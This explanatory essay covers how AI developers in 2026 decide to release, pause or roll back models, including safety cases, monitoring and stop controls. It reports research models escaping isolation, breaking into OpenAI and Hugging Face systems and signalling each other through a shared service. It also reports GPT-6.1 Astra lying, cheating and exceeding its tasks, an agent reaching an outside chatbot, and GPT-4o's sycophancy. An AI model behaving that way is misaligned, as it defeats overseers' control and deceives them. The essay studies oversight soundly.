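A developer that decides alone has a reason to declare a system safe early. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model to test it more may lose customers to less cautious rivals, much as the networks in Florida felt pressure to match each other's calls. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a risky technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage. In the assistant example, a developer that received all of the benefit but paid for only a tenth of the damage would lose 100 million dollars instead of 1 billion, and its threshold would rise from 9.1% to 50%. The threshold would return to 9.1% only if the developer also received only a tenth of the benefit.

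*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. Governments sometimes intervene, however. In 2026, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026).

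An independent assessor has less to gain than the developer from an early release, but it may be too cautious because people can blame it more easily for a disaster than for a delay. It also depends on the developer for data. To check more than the developer's calculations, it needs access to session records and the right to draw its own random sample.

The assessor must also consider which systems developers will submit under its rules. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) studies drug companies that pay for a trial and earn revenue if the regulator approves the drug. Suppose a trial costs 10 million dollars and approval brings in 1 billion. If the regulator approves 5% of useless drugs, testing one brings in 50 million on average, so it is profitable. The company would expect to lose money only if the regulator approved fewer than 1%. AI trials may deter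 weak systems less, because a developer can earn money from users during the trial.

But a stricter threshold is not always better. In the model in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), tightening the threshold beyond a certain point prevents no further false approvals and only discourages companies from testing useful products that would earn little. An expensive clearance process could likewise keep small developers from offering an assistant for a rare disease or a minority language.

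Dividing the decision among several parties would address several of these problems. A public body could set the tolerance, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company. The developer could collect the evidence, and an assessor could verify it. Before the trial, they would agree in writing on what counts as a serious harm, how to sample sessions, the stopping rule, this release's share of the error budget and the result that would trigger a rollback. The developer could not then switch to a more flattering measure or stop the trial when the results happened to look good.

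Written rules cannot cover every fault. OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but none of the launch tests checked for sycophancy. The agreement could let staff or assessors delay a release that has passed its tests, but not approve one that has failed them. They should record the reason for each delay and check later whether the concern was justified.

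## How do AI developers decide today, and how do they reverse a decision?

When AI developers explained their release decisions in 2026, most of the numbers they gave were deadlines and waiting periods. They still relied on judgement to decide whether a model was safe enough.

### OpenAI's three phases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model enters the next phase, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

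| Phase | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and by organisations | Alignment, classifiers, investigation of misuse afterwards |

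OpenAI isolates models during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Most of that isolation ends when staff start using a model for real work. Before then, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays old sessions of its coding agent Codex to see how the new model behaves in them. Before public release, it runs more tests, brings in outside testers for the most capable models, and reviews the alerts from the internal phase.

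OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do for staff. This gives internal deployment an advantage over a public trial, because OpenAI knows how much the models have been used and doesn't have to wait for complaints to find problems. But employees are unusual users, and monitors catch only the kinds of misbehaviour they can recognise.

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The final decision is therefore made by people who must also consider revenue and competitors.

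OpenAI tightened its rules for the research phase after an incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages by writing files to a shared service for software components, and reached the internet through the same service. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

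A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, so no decision about public release could have prevented it. Eighteen months earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before deployment does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use.

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

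In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about a model called Astra after inconclusive tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy bars it from deploying a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards that do this even during development.

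Because OpenAI was unsure whether Astra met the Critical threshold, it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month.

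OpenAI presumed that Astra's capabilities were dangerous until the evidence showed otherwise, which is the stricter of the two possible burdens of proof. The release, however, depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. The standard for that, "sufficiently minimized", sets no numerical threshold, so the decision rested on judgement.

Developers can also disagree about whether to pause at all. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. OpenAI had just had a break-in and Anthropic had not, so both decisions may have been reasonable. Without a stated threshold, though, outsiders can't tell whether the two companies faced different risks or had different standards.

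OpenAI next decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming in late September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

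The cancellation is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercially valuable product at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about how strict the tests are. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and outsiders can't tell from the phrase "the bar" whether both models had to meet the same standard. A later version that passes the same tests would also deserve some suspicion, as would any system patched after a failure.

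A developer can also approve a model for only some customers. OpenAI did this customer by customer with GPT-5.6, and Google restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon. A limited release keeps the model away from most people who would misuse it, but the developer learns little about misuse because vetted customers are the least likely to attempt it. After six months without incident among trusted partners, the developer would know a good deal about the model's reliability but almost nothing about whether its safeguards will withstand public use.

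### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases, the structured arguments with which Waymo clears its software, to safety-critical industries. A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the invented assistant, the large claim might be that its rate of serious harm in the next stage will stay below 1 in 10,000 sessions. It would depend on four smaller claims:

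1. The people in the trial used the assistant much as people in the next stage will.
2. Reviewers and monitors recognised most of the serious harms.
3. Few harms from the trial are still unreported.
4. The number of harms is low enough, given the exposure, to rule out a rate above the tolerance.

A test such as Wald's settles only the fourth claim. If a developer is 95% confident in each of the four claims and its doubts about them are unrelated, it can be only about 81% confident that all four are true. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, it would need nearly 99% confidence in each claim. A developer that reports only the statistical test leaves out most of its doubt. A safety case at least states the other claims so that critics can challenge them.

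OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its training runs. Its early guidelines, from September 2026, cover technical safeguards, operations, and investigations of incidents of model misbehaviour. The company concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of failures in similar parts, whereas the evidence for a new model comes partly from tests that the model may recognise as tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this difficulty along with the company's monitoring and auditing methods.

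A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing, so it matters who else may challenge it. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes and rules on conflicts of interest.

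Such assessors see material that the public can't. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement for *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review of part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. The supplement included an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Readers must trust METR's reading of that evidence, but this is better than having only the developer's.

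### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has sometimes delayed releases as a safeguard. In February 2025, it held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days after a test related to biological weapons gave ambiguous results. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet retelling an investigation by *TIME*, the company's testers spent hours on the results and were still unsure whether the model was safe.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced several longer delays. It postponed pretraining by six weeks, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI systems more capable.

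Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This weakens the case for the delay as a way to buy time for the world, but it doesn't settle whether six weeks is enough to secure a company's weights, which was one of Amodei's reasons for the delay.

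### What can become visible in 14 days

The 14-day wait applies to the use of AI to build better AI. If a faulty model helps train its successor, the fault may spread before anyone notices it. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors by themselves.

Two weeks is long enough to expose faults that are frequent and easy to see. Users noticed the flattery of the GPT-4o update within three days, for example. Two weeks is also long enough for monitors to catch a model openly breaking out of its environment, if it tries to do so in that time.

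For rarer faults, the number of tasks matters more than the number of days. Suppose Anthropic's staff gave a new model 10,000 monitored tasks a day, and the monitors recognised every serious failure. Fourteen days without a serious failure would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 47,000. With 500 tasks a day, they would rule out only a rate above about 1 in 2,300. To rule out a rate of 1 in a million in the same period, staff would have to assign more than 210,000 tasks a day.

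Faults that surface slowly are the hardest to catch. If a model writes subtly wrong code or biases an experiment, nobody may find out until someone builds on the result weeks later. If these faults followed the pattern used earlier for late reports of harm, with half coming to light within 30 days, Anthropic would know of about 15% of them when the wait ended.

Outside evaluators may also need more than fourteen days. Chen's newsletter post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most evaluations, twice the number in a fourteen-day period. METR's active work on GPT-5 in 2025 lasted three weeks.

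A fixed wait has a statistical advantage because nobody can end it early when the results look good on the fifth day. But the number of days doesn't show how much a model has been used, and a model that hardly anyone uses will complete its 14 days without trouble. Anthropic could fix this by also requiring a minimum number of monitored tasks and deciding beforehand which findings would extend the wait.

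### Where the numbers are

The same questions can be put to each of these decisions:

| Decision | Evidence | Condition for going ahead | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and releasing Astra | Tests of cyber capability and safeguards | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | None |
| Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | OpenAI's "bar" for safety | None |
| Starting Anthropic's next pretraining | State of security and alignment | A higher standard than the company had in November | At least six weeks |
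| Using a new Anthropic model for capabilities research | Experience during the wait | The wait is over | 14 days |
| Continuing an OpenAI research run after a top-priority alert | The alert and the model's activity | Staff can show that it was a false alarm | 30 minutes |

All three numbers are lengths of time, and none of the conditions is a harm rate or an amount of use, so nobody could use them to calculate the chance of false clearance. In each case the company made the decision itself. The government's request influenced who got access to GPT-5.6, but that decision was also about which customers to choose, not about a measured rate.

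Developers do publish other numbers, which define how large a disaster has to be to count. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk by events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This definition excludes harms spread across many incidents. If the invented assistant seriously harmed 1,000 people a day, each in a separate conversation, no single incident would come near the threshold.

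OpenAI relies on judgement mainly because each generation of models behaves in ways that earlier evidence didn't cover. The company also expects its practices to change. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which maps those practices to legal requirements, says the older safety policy is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks.

Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in the third version of its scaling policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. Anthropic's reason was that the overall risk depends on several companies, so one company's restraint can't keep it low. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

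These reasons are persuasive for catastrophes that have never happened, but much less so for harms that already occur. Nobody can measure the rate of AI-assisted pandemics, so a precise tolerance for them would be mostly invented. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users can sample conversations, estimate how often its safeguards fail, and say beforehand what failure rate would stop a release. Anthropic's argument about competitors is relevant to how much risk a company should accept, but it isn't a reason to leave that amount unstated.

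In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The government would still need a way to decide when the safety evidence was good enough.

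### Stopping a model

Reversing a decision takes time because someone has to notice a problem, decide to act, and then act. For example, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent being trained on search tasks found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reports that staff stopped the work after 2.5 hours.

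In August OpenAI had described a stricter rule. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default makes sense because a short pause does little harm compared with what an escape may do. If the September alert belonged in that category, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection.

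The last step is now very fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works on the computers that run the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. Output also stops if the control system fails. When monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, they stop the work automatically, without waiting for a human decision.

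These controls are for research, but the same three delays matter for a public product. Suppose the invented assistant has ten million sessions a day and turns out to cause serious harm in 1 in 1,000 of them, ten times the tolerated rate.

| Delay before the assistant stops | Serious harms in the meantime |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 4 |
| 30 minutes | about 210 |
| 2.5 hours | about 1,040 |
| 24 hours | 10,000 |
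| 5 days | 50,000 |

The sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use for about five days, and restoring the old version took only about one of them, so an instant switch would have saved only about a day. A developer that wants faster rollbacks should probably work first on detecting problems sooner and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a rollback.

A developer can often avoid a full rollback by closing the accounts of people who misuse a model, withdrawing a permission such as internet access, or limiting a dangerous ability to vetted users. OpenAI offers its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences through two restricted programmes, Daybreak and Rosalind. Because these steps have little effect on ordinary users, they are justified on weaker evidence than a full rollback. A rollback also needs an earlier version that still works and was acceptable.

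### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback can't repair harm already done or recall copied weights, which is why Anthropic's delay to secure its weights comes before training. People can also copy part of a hosted model without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and the imitation keeps working after the developer withdraws the original. OpenAI's investigators look for patterns across several accounts to find customers who do this.

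If a developer has used a faulty model internally to write code, label training data or choose experiments, the model's mistakes remain in the company's systems after staff stop using it. The developer can reverse them only if it has kept a record of what the model worked on. The best argument for waiting before using a new model in capabilities research is that its errors could become part of the next model.

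### Reporting duties and the European code

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's law will allow 72 hours from January 2027. If the July break-in had been reportable under both, with the clocks starting on 5 July, New York would have heard by 8 July and California by 20 July. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. (A notice to a regulator can be much shorter than a technical report, so the dates aren't a measure of OpenAI's diligence.)

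These deadlines are long compared with the stages of a release. If use of a new system doubles every week, daily use grows by about a third in 72 hours and more than quadruples in 15 days. A developer could clear a system for two more weekly stages before it had to report an incident from the first stage to California. Mandatory reporting helps regulators learn from incidents across companies, but the developer still needs its own rule for stopping.

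The European code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to staged deployment. One of its example safeguards is staged access, in which a developer can begin with vetted users, widen access gradually based on monitoring after release, and hold back the weights at first. Signatories also agree to keep gathering evidence once a model is on the market, for instance through user feedback and channels for reporting problems. Under the code, each developer decides how many sessions, or how many harms, should separate one stage from the next.
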